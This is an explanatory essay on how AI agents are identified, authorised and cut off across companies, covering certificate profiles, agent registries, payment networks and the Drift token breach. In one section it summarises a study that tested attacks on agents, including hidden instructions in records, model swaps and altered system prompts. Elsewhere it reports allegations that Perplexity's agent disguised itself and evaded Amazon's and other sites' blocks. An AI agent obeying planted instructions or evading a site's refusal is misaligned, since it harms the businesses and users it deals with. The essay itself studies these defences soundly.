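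The CAs are stopping earlier. Let's Encrypt's *Ending TLS Client Authentication* (2025) set a deadline of 8 July 2026 for customers who already used a special option. DigiCert's *Removing the client authentication EKU from public TLS certificates* sets 1 March 2027 as the last date for every brand and type, including its QWACs. Certificates issued before then stay valid until they expire. Since a web certificate can currently last 200 days, a few could work until mid-September 2027.

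Ryan Hurst, who writes the blog Unmitigated Risk, thinks the separation is right. Card terminals that relied on the same roots as websites held back the move away from SHA-1. Changes made for websites can also disrupt other systems that share their roots. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will reject certificates from CAs whose own keys are of a common type called P-256. This is part of Google's move to cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers. Websites have just over three months to replace affected certificates. Suppliers' order systems that relied on the same roots would face the same deadline, set by a browser maker with its own users in mind.

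DigiCert offers two other roots for client certificates, but neither Chrome nor Firefox accepts them. The hinge supplier would have to decide for itself whether to accept them.

### Domain names for machines, and authority for agents

Hurst distinguishes three situations. A company identifying its own machines to one another should run a private CA. A company with a few known partners should exchange roots with them directly. He calls public certificates a "false economy" here, because a system set up to accept them may let in anyone who can buy one from the same CA. The difficult case is when a company may hear from thousands of strangers. Today such companies mostly give each customer's software a secret code or accept connections only from listed network addresses, and both methods require earlier contact.

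For that case, Unmitigated Risk describes a certificate that names a machine by its domain, such as orders.example.com. A CA would check that the applicant controls the domain, as it does for websites. Domain names are unique, unlike personal and company names. A longer web address in the certificate could identify one service within a company. The CAs would issue these certificates from separate roots, so that a problem with old machines could not delay changes to the web again.

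With such a certificate, the hinge supplier could verify that the order came from whoever controls the furniture maker's domain. Hurst wants the rules to state that the certificate does not make the sender an approved customer. He took no position on whether the CA/Browser Forum should write the rules. Its members had begun to discuss the idea, but most of the examples they offered were old systems already due for repair.

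His proposal would reuse checks that CAs perform millions of times, which is much better than inventing new ones. But it leaves out the root program. Nobody decides which CAs order systems should accept, so the Forum could write good rules for machine certificates and have nobody to enforce them.

In a separate essay, Hurst argues that an agent's name matters less than its delegated authority, meaning what someone has allowed it to do on their behalf. Companies already give their own programs credentials, an approach called workload identity. This works well when engineers know in advance which programs will communicate, but an agent with an open-ended task may need services that nobody listed beforehand. Hurst compares such an agent to a consultant carrying the chief executive's badge around a building, and an ordinary program to a robot arm bolted to the floor. A guard who meets the consultant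 needs to know who sent her, what for, and whether the assignment is still in force.

Hurst therefore prefers to build on identity systems designed for people, in which a user grants an application limited access and can later withdraw it. He concedes that workload identity is adequate for agents with short, well-defined jobs, and that his approach fails with older systems that accept only passwords. In those systems, an agent that logs in with an employee's password appears in the records as the employee, and the only way to stop it is to change the password.

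The two arguments are compatible. A domain certificate could show the supplier which company sent the order, and a separate signed statement could show that the company's purchasing manager had authorized the agent to spend that much on hinges. The supplier needs both before it ships anything. But Unmitigated Risk finds no identity protocol in use that can fully express the mix of permissions, prohibitions and required approvals that companies set for human staff.

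### A certificate with a trust level and a kill switch

*X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026) proposes putting an agent's name and authority in a single certificate. It extends the standard certificate format with a block of data that records the agent's owner, the platform that runs it, the actions it may take, how many times it may pass its authority on to other agents, and a trust level.

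| Level | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| 0, unknown | Read and monitor |
| 1, registered | Also search, summarise and send alerts |
| 2, verified | Also create and change records and send messages |
| 3, trusted | Also buy, pay and approve purchase orders |
| 4, critical | Also delete data or make large payments, after a person approves each action |

Before accepting a request, a relying party must check that the certificate lists the action and that the trust level is high enough for it. An agent can create a helper agent only with the same or fewer permissions and the same or a lower trust level.

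The scheme is easy to get wrong. Sharif's own sample certificate is for a level 2 purchasing agent with permission to purchase and approve orders. Both actions require level 3, so a supplier that followed the rules would refuse them.

The CA's signature also does not guarantee that the listed permissions make sense. The CA must confirm that an authorised platform made the request and that the owner controls the domain, but Sharif leaves judging the permissions to the platform and the relying party. The hinge supplier would see "purchase" in a signed certificate, but the CA would have checked only that the word was written correctly. Software that does not recognise the new block may ignore it, along with the limits it contains, and still accept the certificate.

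Companies with no existing relationship gain the least. Sharif forbids a relying party to accept another organisation's trust levels or permissions unless someone has explicitly set up that relationship. The precaution is sensible, but it means that a supplier that has never heard of the furniture maker cannot rely on its trust level of 3.

The certificate can also contain the address of a kill switch. Someone sends that address a signed request containing the certificate's serial number, and the platform must halt the agent at once, record who asked and why, and never restart it under the same certificate. If the address cannot be reached, the platform must treat the agent as revoked. That rule prevents an agent from running without a working switch, but it also lets an attacker stop the agent by taking the address offline. Sharif requires the request to be authenticated but doesn't specify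 who may send it, so the supplier might have no right to use the address even though it can read it in the certificate.

For ordinary revocation, Sharif recommends a live query to the CA's status service at every interaction, with answers updated within 60 seconds. Let's Encrypt dropped such queries because of a privacy problem that also applies here, since the CA would learn which companies do business with each other and how often.

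Any CA may issue these certificates. The relying party must trace them to "a trusted root", but Sharif names nobody to keep the list of roots, audit the issuers or remove a bad one. The hypothetical issuer in the sample certificate is CrossCert, the Korean company that cut the scope of its own audit in the Symantec case. CrossCert may have changed since then, but the profile makes no one responsible for checking.

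### Three systems with their own root or registry

The finance sector already has its own certificate system, which X9, an American standards body for the industry, launched with DigiCert and governs. The system has its own root, and its certificates can identify both the caller and the service it calls. A bank and a payment company that both accept the X9 root can therefore recognise each other's machines without exchanging roots first. DigiCert says that X9's policy and operations teams control the system independently of the browser makers, and Unmitigated Risk says that auditors examine it under WebTrust.

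DigiCert's *CA/Browser Forum 11-20-2025* (2025) reports that Chrome's staff, at a forum meeting in November 2025, called X9 a good alternative for connections in which both sides present certificates. DigiCert sells X9 certificates. X9 plans to expand beyond finance, but for now a furniture maker and a hinge supplier are unlikely to have its root installed.

OpenAgenet is a more ambitious attempt at a shared root, designed for agents and the tools they use. *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (Xu, 2026), from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, describes how it works. A company first applies to a registrar, which checks that the company holds the key for the identity it claims. The registrar signs a credential and passes the application to a central service called Root. If Root accepts it, directory services may list the agent, and other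 companies can verify the whole chain of signatures before dealing with the agent.

A committee decides which registrars and directories may operate. It can admit, suspend, restore or expel them if enough members vote to do so. A blockchain records these decisions, which makes them hard to alter. Root then issues a credential to each approved registrar. A registrar needs both the approval and the credential, so losing either one shuts it out. The committee also limits each registrar to certain fields, such as manufacturing or medicine.

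This separation of powers is the most developed in any of these designs, but much of it is still a plan. Xu calls the voting committee the "intended direction" after an initial period of stewardship, and the governance model does not provide for an outside auditor. Xu also acknowledges that a compromised Root or a captured committee could produce evidence that looks valid. A registrar's credential proves that a legal company stands behind an agent only if that registrar's policy requires the check.

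The tests so far measure speed. On one computer, about 5,000 entries passed from registration to the directories in 21 to 24 seconds, and a slower trial across three machines also completed. Three business examples, including an online shop, had passed offline checks but had no evidence yet from live runs.

The Agent Name Service would assign names to agents and let other agents find them, much as the domain name system does for websites. A naming service like this becomes a shared authority once enough companies rely on it, because it decides who gets a name. Hurst's domain certificates would avoid creating a new authority of this kind, since companies already own domains and have established ways to dispute who owns them.

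| Design | Who admits issuers | Who audits them | Who can exclude them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif's certificate profile | Nobody centrally; any CA may issue | Not specified | Only each relying party, for itself |
| X9 | X9's teams govern the system; the sources do not describe admission | Auditors under WebTrust criteria | The sources do not say |
| OpenAgenet | A committee, by vote, and then Root | No outside auditor in the governance model | The committee, or Root by withholding its credential |
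| Agent Name Service | Xu does not say | Xu does not say | Xu does not say |

### Companies that vouch for their own agents

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings for agents. In the first, one organisation controls all the agents. In the second, several organisations agree on common rules. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. X9 belongs to the second setting. The hinge supplier and the furniture maker are in the third, where Reid and colleagues expect the available controls to be hardest for any one company to apply.

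In a federation, organisations accept one another's issuers without placing a common authority above them. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) built a version in which every company runs a certificate authority (CA) for its own agents. Before two companies do business, they exchange their CAs' public keys. Each can then verify the other's certificates while keeping its own rules and records.

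When the furniture maker's agent sends a request, it signs the message with its private key and attaches its certificate. A checkpoint at the supplier, which runs outside any AI model, verifies the signature and confirms that the furniture maker's CA issued the certificate. It checks that the certificate is still valid and that the supplier has not blocked the furniture maker. It also checks the agent's configuration and the requested action. If the request passes, the supplier's agent answers it, and the checkpoint records each access to the supplier's data in a signed log.

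The federation's most valuable rule is its name constraint, which lets a CA issue certificates only for its own organisation. If the furniture maker's CA issues a certificate that names a bank, the supplier's checkpoint rejects it. Most web roots have no such limit. With the constraint, a break-in at one CA exposes only the partners of the company that runs it, though the intruder can still create any number of false agents in that company's name.

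Nguyen and Husain chose not to put a shared root above the companies because they saw its main security benefit as restricting each CA to its own names, which the constraint does directly. But the operator of a shared root can also check that a public key belongs to a real furniture maker and not to a thief with a convincing website. In a federation, the supplier has to check this itself before exchanging keys.

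That work grows quickly. If *n* companies all deal directly with one another, they need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 exchanges of keys. Eight companies need 28, and 10,000 companies need almost 50 million. Few companies deal with all the others, so the real number would be lower, but each new partner would still mean another check. Nguyen and Husain list a common way to find and join federations as future work.

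The two designs can be combined. A shared body could check each company once and sign its CA's key, with a constraint that limits the CA to the company's own name. The supplier would then recognise newcomers, and a failure at one company's CA would stay contained. But a failure of the shared body could still affect every company, and companies would again need to agree on who may run that body and who may remove it.

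### Checking which model an agent runs

A valid certificate does not show whether someone has replaced the AI model that uses its key, so Nguyen and Husain also check the agent's configuration. They compare the model with the approved one and confirm that a selected tool runs the approved code. They also compute a hash of the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), and changing even one word of the prompt changes the hash.

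In their simulation, the organisation that receives a request makes these checks on its own agent before it replies. Their published software also lets the receiver check the caller. The caller's CA writes the approved configuration into the agent's credential, and each request carries a signed report of what the agent is running at that moment. The receiver compares the two. In October 2026 Nguyen and Husain examined several other open-source tools and found none that let an outside company do this.

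The report comes from the computer that runs the agent, so an intruder who controls that computer can falsify it. The system does not yet include the special security hardware needed to prevent this. The furniture maker also approves its own configurations. The supplier can use the check to detect whether the agent has changed since approval, but not to judge whether the approved model buys hinges well.

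### Fourteen attacks in a simulated federation

To test the design, Nguyen and Husain simulated eight organisations, each with five agents that handled student records: one each for admissions, financial aid, the registrar's office and advising, plus a liaison that dealt with outsiders. The organisations used six different software frameworks. The attack tests involved only two of the organisations and two of the frameworks, and most took place inside one organisation.

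They tried 14 attacks on agents running five models. They wrote each attack in five wordings and tried each wording three times on each model, for 75 trials per attack. They began with no defences and added one group of checks at a time. A panel of five AI models read the results and voted on whether each attack had been stopped.

| Attack | Stopped with no defences | Stopped with all checks |
|---|---|---|
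| A stranger without credentials asks for a student's grades | 20% | 100% |
| A partner's CA vouches for an organisation it does not own | 75% | 100% |
| A compromised partner sends harmful content | 37% | 100% |
| Someone swaps the agent's model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone alters the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| One organisation tells another to change its own records | 15% | 71% |
| Records contain hidden instructions for the agent | 51% | 52% |
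| One request combines private data from two offices | 31% | 32% |

Overall, the share of attacks stopped rose from 43% to 84%. For three of the 14 attacks, including the false certificate and the altered prompt, Nguyen and Husain ran only the first stage and the stage that should stop the attack, and worked out the rest by reasoning. For the 11 attacks they tested at every stage, the share rose from 40% to 80%. Legitimate tasks succeeded 92% of the time with the checks and 91% without them, and the checks took less than a thousandth of a second per request.

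The checks worked best where a rule could decide the outcome. No model detected when one model was swapped for another, because the replacement did its job, but comparing the model's name with the approved name caught the swap every time. The federation does not prevent an agent with a valid certificate and an unaltered prompt from reading hidden malicious instructions in a note and obeying them. The checks also let through the combination of data from two offices, because honest requests look the same, though the system flags it for a person to review.

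With the certificate checks on, the system stopped 93% of attacks involving a compromised partner, up from 37%. The true rate was probably close to 100%, because the panel returned no verdict in four of the five failures. But the check works by refusing contact with a partner that the organisation has already revoked, so the experiment does not show how soon anyone would learn of the break-in. DigiNotar's partners waited six weeks to find out. Nguyen and Husain also tested revocation only for whole organisations, not whether the supplier could block one faulty agent and keep trading with the rest of the company.

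The simulation ran as a single process on one computer, so signatures never crossed a network and no revocation notice had to reach a distant company. The program stored each certificate's expiry date outside the signed text, so an attacker who could edit the certificate could have extended it. These shortcuts are reasonable in a first test of whether the rules give the right answers, but many failures on the web came from the parts the simulation left out. For example, some browsers never received revocations.

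The scoring has weaknesses too. Four of the five judges were models that also took part as agents, although the judges agreed on 96% of their votes. In the early stages, three of the five models sometimes returned empty replies, which the panel may have scored as real ones. Results for attacks that no check addressed still moved by 10 to 25 percentage points between stages, so small differences mean little. The models, among them GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were well behind those available in 2026. Current models might refuse more of the attacks without the checks, which would reduce the checks' measured benefit. The results for the rules should change less with newer models, because the rules do not depend on the model's judgement.

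Organisations in the simulation could read one another's records but not cause changes to them, and this rule stopped most of the unauthorised edits. It would also prevent trade, because an order for 40,000 hinges is a request to change the supplier's records. The supplier would instead need a rule that accepts orders within agreed limits, which is the delegated authority Hurst has in mind.

### Standards still in progress

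Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the gaps in the infrastructure that other controls depend on. X9 serves one sector, OpenAgenet is a pilot, and a federation covers only companies that have already exchanged keys, so none of them gives agents an issuer that companies with no prior relationship accept by default.

Standards bodies have finished some of the parts. In 2020 NIST, the US standards institute, published general guidance on "zero trust" networks, which check every request on arrival instead of trusting everything inside the network. Nguyen and Husain built their checkpoint on this principle, but NIST wrote the guidance for company networks, not for agents that buy from strangers.

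In 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises the internet's protocols, published a format for signed reports about a device or program. Its working group on workload identity, WIMSE, is writing formats for credentials and for proving that a program holds the matching key. Both were still drafts in 2026, but Nguyen and Husain already use them in their software. Hurst thinks this work is important but deals with a different layer from delegated authority.

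The OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for logging in to websites and applications, surveyed identity for agents in a 2025 white paper. It paid particular attention to chains of delegation, in which one agent passes part of a task to another, which may pass it on again. Each handoff should narrow the authority and keep a record of the person who first granted it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Control the Chain, Secure the System* quotes the foundation's warning of an "interoperability nightmare" if incompatible identity systems tried to communicate.

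Sharif's certificate profile is also an IETF draft, but it is an individual submission that no working group has adopted. Its technical identifiers fall under a number registered to Sharif's company, CyberSecAI. The current version expires on 26 January 2027 unless he renews or replaces it.

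## Agent registries run by web gatekeepers and payment networks

X9 and OpenAgenet can exclude a bad agent only from companies that have agreed to rely on them. Cloudflare's network handles traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites, and the card networks Visa and Mastercard handle payments between buyers and sellers. These three companies can already refuse traffic or payments, and each now keeps a list of agents it accepts.

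### How an agent signs a web request

Websites have usually recognised well-behaved bots by the names they send, which anyone can copy, or by their network addresses, which may belong to a cloud company that later rents them to someone else. Web Bot Auth replaces both with a signature. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft for the IETF by engineers at Cloudflare and Google, describes how it works.

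1. The agent's operator creates a key pair and publishes the public key in a file at a fixed address on its own domain.
2. Before each request, the agent uses the private key to sign a short text. This contains at least the name of the site it is calling, the address of the key file, and the times when the signature was made and will expire, preferably no more than 24 hours apart.
3. The agent sends the request with the signature, a list of what the signature covers, and the address of the key file.
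4. The site, or a company that screens traffic for it, fetches the key file unless it has a stored copy, and verifies the signature.
5. The site applies its own policy to that address. It can admit the agent, limit its requests or block it.

The scheme still depends on CAs, even though no CA vouches for the agent, because the site fetches the key file over an ordinary encrypted connection. An attacker with a false certificate for the furniture maker's domain and a way to intercept the traffic could supply a false key.

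A valid signature shows that someone holding a key published at a given address signed the text. According to Meunier and Major, it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator whose address gets a bad reputation can switch to another. The method helps sites recognise honest agents, but sites must still decide how to treat the rest.

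The minimum signature does not cover the content of a request, so anyone who obtained a signed order for 40,000 hinges could attach its signature to an order for 400,000 until the signature expired. The agent can prevent this by also signing a digest of the order, but Meunier and Major leave that optional because most bots only fetch pages.

They also define no revocation. If a thief steals the key, the operator deletes it from the file, and each site stops accepting it when it next refreshes its copy. A site that cannot reach the file must keep the key it has stored, because otherwise one outage would disable an honest agent everywhere. But this rule may also help a thief who can take the file offline. Sharif's kill switch instead treats an unreachable address as a revocation.

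The working group planned to submit finished specifications for approval in April 2026, but the first version it adopted dates from September. The IETF (2026) agenda for a 22 July meeting gave 40 minutes each to this draft and to an alternative, a proposal for anonymous bot authentication.

The charter of the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* group limits its work to sites meant mainly for human visitors and excludes interfaces between agents. It therefore covers the hinge supplier's online shop but not its automated order system. The charter also rules out assigning reputations to bots, so the group will standardise how an agent proves its identity and leave others to decide which agents to allow.

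### How Cloudflare decides which agents to recognise

Cloudflare makes that decision for its own network. Its *The age of agents* introduced "signed agents" as an extension of an older programme for recognising bots. The current policy, *Verified bots*, covers both bots and agents.

To be admitted, an agent must identify itself honestly and not abuse its access. It can identify itself with a Web Bot Auth signature, a published list of network addresses, or a check through the domain name system. A signature alone is not enough, because the agent must also follow sites' instructions to bots, keep its request rate reasonable, and have no record of attacking sites or evading their owners' wishes.

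The operator applies through a form in Cloudflare's dashboard, and accepted agents appear in a public directory. Applicants once had to ask support staff why Cloudflare had rejected them, but the dashboard now shows the reason. Cloudflare's older *Verified Bots Policy* required more than 1,000 requests a day across several domains, which would have excluded a furniture maker's purchasing agent. The current policy mentions no such minimum.

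Cloudflare labels an agent "direct" if only its operator can send requests with it, and "intermediary" if many customers can. A site that trusts the operator of an intermediary may have no reason to trust every customer who uses it. Cloudflare is experimenting with passing on information about the customer, so that a site could refuse one troublesome customer without refusing the others.

Cloudflare's grounds for removing an agent include unpatched vulnerabilities, a break-in, and traffic that does not match the agent's stated purpose. Cloudflare may also drop all of an organisation's agents if it breaks the rules repeatedly, or if one of its agents complies while another does not. That clause addresses the problem StartCom posed for Mozilla, where an owner in trouble could have continued under a second name. It also means that a large developer could lose access for all its other products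 because of one bad one.

Cloudflare revoked the verified status of Perplexity, an AI search engine company, in August 2025. It published tests suggesting that Perplexity used disguised crawlers to read sites that had barred it, but Perplexity disputed this. Cloudflare gave far more detail than Google had given about Netlock that May, but Cloudflare's policy does not commit it to giving public reasons and describes no appeal.

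Cloudflare has one clear advantage over a root program because it monitors agents' traffic continuously, whereas root programs depend heavily on yearly audits. But no outside auditor examines Cloudflare's judgement, and there is no public log where outsiders could find its mistakes.

### One company as the licensing body

Critics saw a danger in this early on. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, praised signed requests as the right long-term method, but objected that the design makes Cloudflare both the arbiter of which agents are acceptable and the way in. He thought this good for Cloudflare's business and bad for an open system. (The site that published him promotes a verification scheme of its own.)

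The IETF group had the same worry. A *DRAFT Charter* said the design should introduce no new "choke points" around the identity of programs other than browsers. Under the softer wording of the approved charter, the group should take care "to avoid architectural bottlenecks" while considering the burden on bots and sites.

Cloudflare answers that each customer can set its own policy for agents on its site and need not follow the list, and that anyone can keep a list. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose a common format for registries and for the "cards" in which agents describe themselves. Two of them work at Cloudflare and the third at Amazon. A registry can be a plain text file of web addresses on a public server, so a trade association for hardware suppliers could publish its own.

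An open format makes it easier for sites to leave Cloudflare's list but gives them no reason to do so. Most site owners don't want to investigate agents, which is partly why they pay Cloudflare, and many will keep whatever settings it recommends. Guerreiro and colleagues also allow private registries that only authorised parties can read, so an agent's operator might be refused by hundreds of sites without learning which list had left it out. Browser makers also have discretion over which certificate authorities to trust, but they publish their root stores.

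For now, a refusal by Cloudflare harms an agent less than a refusal by Chrome harms a certificate authority (CA). The agent can still use most of the web, plus the sites of any Cloudflare customers that choose to admit it, while a CA that one large browser rejects loses nearly all its customers. This would change if the other companies that screen web traffic copied Cloudflare's list, as Linux distributions copied Mozilla's list of trusted CAs.

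### Amazon against Perplexity

Online shops have not traditionally required web browsers to identify themselves with proof. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, filed in November 2025 under American laws against unauthorised access to computers, concerns whether the same should be true of AI agents. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an AI assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon alleged that Comet was disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser, and that when Amazon blocked it, Perplexity changed the software to get round the block.

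Amazon argued that outside agents should identify themselves and respect a shop's decision about whether to deal with them. Perplexity replied that an agent working for a customer has the customer's permissions and needs no separate ones. Perplexity also accused Amazon of wanting to keep people looking at its adverts.

In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction ordering Perplexity to keep Comet out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's store. She found strong evidence that Comet had entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. The appeals court paused the order later that month. Neither ruling was a final decision on who was right.

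The judge's distinction between the two permissions matters for every registry. If the shop's permission is necessary, its list of acceptable agents has legal force, and an agent that evades it may be breaking the law. If the customer's permission is enough, the shop can still try to block agents, but it must rely on technical means.

Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves is stronger than its claim that it may refuse any agent it likes. A shop that cannot tell an agent from a person cannot limit a faulty agent or warn its developer. The claim to refuse any agent is harder to accept without reservation, because Amazon has its own shopping assistants and may gain when a rival's agent stays out, as Google may when a rival CA leaves Chrome's root store. The two demands also conflict, because developers have good reason to disguise their agents if shops use identification mainly to turn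 them away.

### What Visa and Mastercard require

Payment networks can offer the ability to pay to agents that identify themselves. Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with Cloudflare, in October 2025. The protocol uses Web Bot Auth to sign requests, and Digital Transactions reports that Mastercard and American Express are adopting Web Bot Auth too.

A company that wants its agents to pay through Visa must first become an approved participant in the Visa Intelligent Commerce programme. Visa also requires certification and compliance checks, and registration with the Visa Agent Registry Service. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, Visa vets agents for trust and reliability and gives each approved agent its own signing key.

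The merchant and Visa then each check the agent's signature. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, the merchant reconstructs the signed text from the request and verifies the signature with the agent's public key. The signed message indicates whether the agent intends to view a product or buy it, and can also carry data that helps the merchant recognise an existing customer. When the agent asks for the card credentials, Visa validates the agent's signature against its own registry.

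That second check gives Visa its power, because an agent that Visa has removed from its registry should not be able to obtain the credentials at all, even if the merchant is careless or has never heard of the protocol. A browser maker can likewise enforce its decisions without help from websites.

Mastercard's Agent Pay works similarly. Digital Transactions' *Eye on Agentic Commerce* says that Mastercard registers and verifies each agent before it may transact, and that agents pay with "agentic tokens" instead of ordinary card numbers. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* says that in March 2026 Mastercard added Verifiable Intent, which links the customer's identity, the instructions and the result of the purchase in one tamper-resistant record.

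The two networks differ more in their written rules. By April 2026, Visa's public rulebook had explicit provisions on agents, while Mastercard's did not mention them and Mastercard governed agents through its product programmes, according to *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that Visa requires the company that lets users buy through agents to register, verify the user's instructions, enforce limits that match them, and keep records.

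Both schemes are still young. In April, Visa (2026) announced that it was piloting Intelligent Commerce Connect, a simpler way to join, with a few partners. In June, Visa (2026) announced a partnership with OpenAI and a directory of agents and merchants that it had verified.

### Who pays for a wrong purchase

The law firm Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight. The booking meets every condition the traveller set, but leaves only one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The traveller says no sensible person would have authorised it. A signed record of the instructions, such as Mastercard's, would not settle the dispute, because the traveller gave no instructions about connection times.

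In the United States the answer depends largely on how the agent paid.

| Payment | Rule | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer from a consumer's bank account | The law presumes a payment authorised if the consumer gave the agent the credentials, even if it exceeded its instructions | The consumer |
| Consumer credit card | The consumer can dispute goods not accepted or not delivered as agreed | The merchant |
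| Company payment order or wire transfer | The payment binds the customer if the bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith | The company that paid |
| Stablecoin (a digital token tied to a currency) through the x402 protocol | No right to reverse the payment | Whoever paid |

These rules mostly settle matters between customers and their banks. A customer can still sue the agent platform for exceeding its authority, and courts would have to decide these claims case by case. Following the network's rules probably protects the platform from fines, but not from these lawsuits.

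Merchants have reason to worry about the second row, because a shopper who simply dislikes what the agent chose can call it a failed delivery, and the bank may return the money at the merchant's expense. Too many of these reversals, called chargebacks, can bring penalties or leave the merchant unable to take cards. Large merchants can use contracts to pass the risk to agent platforms, but small ones rarely have the bargaining power.

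Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* concedes that nobody has a settled way to reverse a faulty payment once agents pay other agents thousands of times an hour. Worldpay, which processes payments for merchants, takes much the same view in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*.

### What contracts add to exclusion

| | Browser root programs | Cloudflare | Visa and Mastercard |
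|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | Published rules and outside audits | Published conditions and Cloudflare's own review | Registration and vetting; public documents give few detailed criteria |
| Reasons for refusal | Public, but sometimes vague | Shown to the applicant | No public commitment found in their introductory documents |
| Appeal | None outside the program | None described | None described in those documents |
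| Financial consequences | A removed CA loses its business | None set out in the policy | Fines, chargebacks and contract claims |
| Who else can refuse | Other root programs | Each website | The customer, the bank and the merchant |

The root programs are more open than Visa, even though Google's notice on Chunghwa and Netlock was thin. The public can read years of argument about Entrust, whereas Visa omits some security details and proprietary information from the public edition of its rules.

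Payment networks have stronger enforcement because contracts connect the parties. Visa's rules bind its member banks, which have contracts with merchants and service providers. Visa's *TPA Registration Program FAQs* requires banks to investigate the business model, finances and background of the outside payment companies they use. A browser maker has no comparable chain of contracts, and the hinge supplier has no contract with the CA that issued a certificate it accepts.

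Contracts also allow smaller penalties. Root programs have few penalties short of exclusion, but a payment network can fine a company and leave it in business. A bank can restrict agents' use of its own cards without waiting for Visa. Customers can also withdraw an agent's authority, if the platform applies the change before the next purchase, as Goodwin recommends.

Liability encourages care only if it falls on someone who can prevent the harm. CAs seldom pay when a stranger relies on a bad certificate. Credit-card chargebacks do assign the loss, but usually to the merchant, who neither built the agent nor admitted it to the network. The network that approved a careless agent may lose only some reputation. If Visa had to refund merchants for purchases by agents it should have rejected, it would have a much stronger reason to vet agents well, though it would probably also admit fewer of them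 and charge more.

The networks also can't control purchases made outside their payment systems. Card rules don't apply to an agent that pays in stablecoins through x402, or to one that orders on credit, as companies often do. If the furniture maker's agent repeats its order for hinges every ten minutes and the supplier invoices at the end of the month, Visa has no payment to refuse, and the supplier may ship several lorryloads before anybody tries to pay.

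## Cutting off an agent that works across several companies

In August 2025 a thief took data from many companies by stealing the access they had given Drift, an AI chat agent. Businesses buy Drift from the software company Salesloft and put it on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many also connect it to their customer records at Salesforce, a separate company.

Drift connects to a customer's Salesforce account through OAuth, a standard that lets one application use an account on another without the password. The customer approves the connection once. Salesforce then gives Drift an access token, which Drift sends with each request, and a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens. A thief who copies the tokens can make the same requests as Drift.

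### The Drift breach

Salesloft hired Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, to investigate. According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the company's page of security notices, the intruder got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud systems and took customers' tokens. Google's report, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations.

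Salesloft says it detected the problem itself. On 20 August it worked with Salesforce to revoke all of Drift's Salesforce tokens, for every customer at once. But as far as anyone has reported, the thief had already finished with Salesforce by then, so almost all of the exposure came from detection time, the first term in the exposure formula.

Cloudflare (2025) published the most detailed account by a customer. The thief first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce records on 12 August, spent several days learning how they were organised, and on 17 August copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare did not know that Salesloft's action on 20 August concerned its data until Salesforce and Salesloft notified it on 23 August.

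Salesloft's first public notice mentioned only a "security issue" and asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce. Reconnecting was risky because it gave new tokens to Salesloft, whose systems the intruder could perhaps still enter. Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce, dates Salesloft's admission of data theft to 26 August. Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion runs until 5 September, when Salesloft took Drift offline, although it had seen no sign of continuing misuse.

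Salesloft also underestimated the theft, at first indicating that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August Google confirmed that the thief had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and had used them on 9 August to get into a very small number of Google email accounts. Google then revoked these tokens, eight days after the Salesforce tokens had been revoked. Elastic, a software company, never received a warning that it was affected, but it investigated anyway and found that the email connection had exposed one of its accounts.

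| What the thief had or might have | Who could cancel it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Drift's tokens for Salesforce | Salesloft and Salesforce, for all customers | 20 August |
| Drift's tokens for Google email | Google | After its finding of 28 August |
| Keys that customers had set up to connect Drift to other applications | Each customer, inside each application | Whenever the customer acted on Salesloft's advice |
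| Passwords and keys in the stolen records | Whoever had issued each one | Cloudflare replaced 104 of its own by 29 August |

The last row lists the thief's main target. Larsen and colleagues found that the thief searched the stolen records for cloud access keys and passwords. Revoking Drift's tokens did not cancel these, so customers had to find them in their own records, replace them and check their logs for misuse. Cloudflare also disconnected every other outside application from Salesforce and reconnected them with new secrets. It told its customers on 2 September, 16 days after the theft.

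Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, blames the lack of a shared protocol. Each company accepted Drift's tokens separately and had no standard way to learn that another had cancelled them. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells identity software. The argument fits the Salesforce thefts poorly, because one central revocation cancelled those tokens and still came too late. It fits the email tokens better, because a warning on 20 August to every company that had issued tokens to Drift might have prompted Google to act eight days sooner. However, Salesloft would first have had to suspect that those tokens were at risk.

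### Four ways to cut off an agent

The thief in the Drift case was a person using an agent's access. A malfunctioning agent is harder to cut off, because it may have work under way at several companies. Suppose the furniture maker's agent has ordered hinges, asked a freight company's agent to book a lorry, and scheduled a payment at the bank, and then starts to repeat the order.

| Act | Who can do it | What it stops | What may continue |
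|---|---|---|---|
| Block the agent locally | The hinge supplier | New requests to the supplier | The agent's dealings with the freight company and the bank |
| Revoke its credential | The issuer | New requests wherever services learn of the revocation | The program itself, and any other credentials it holds |
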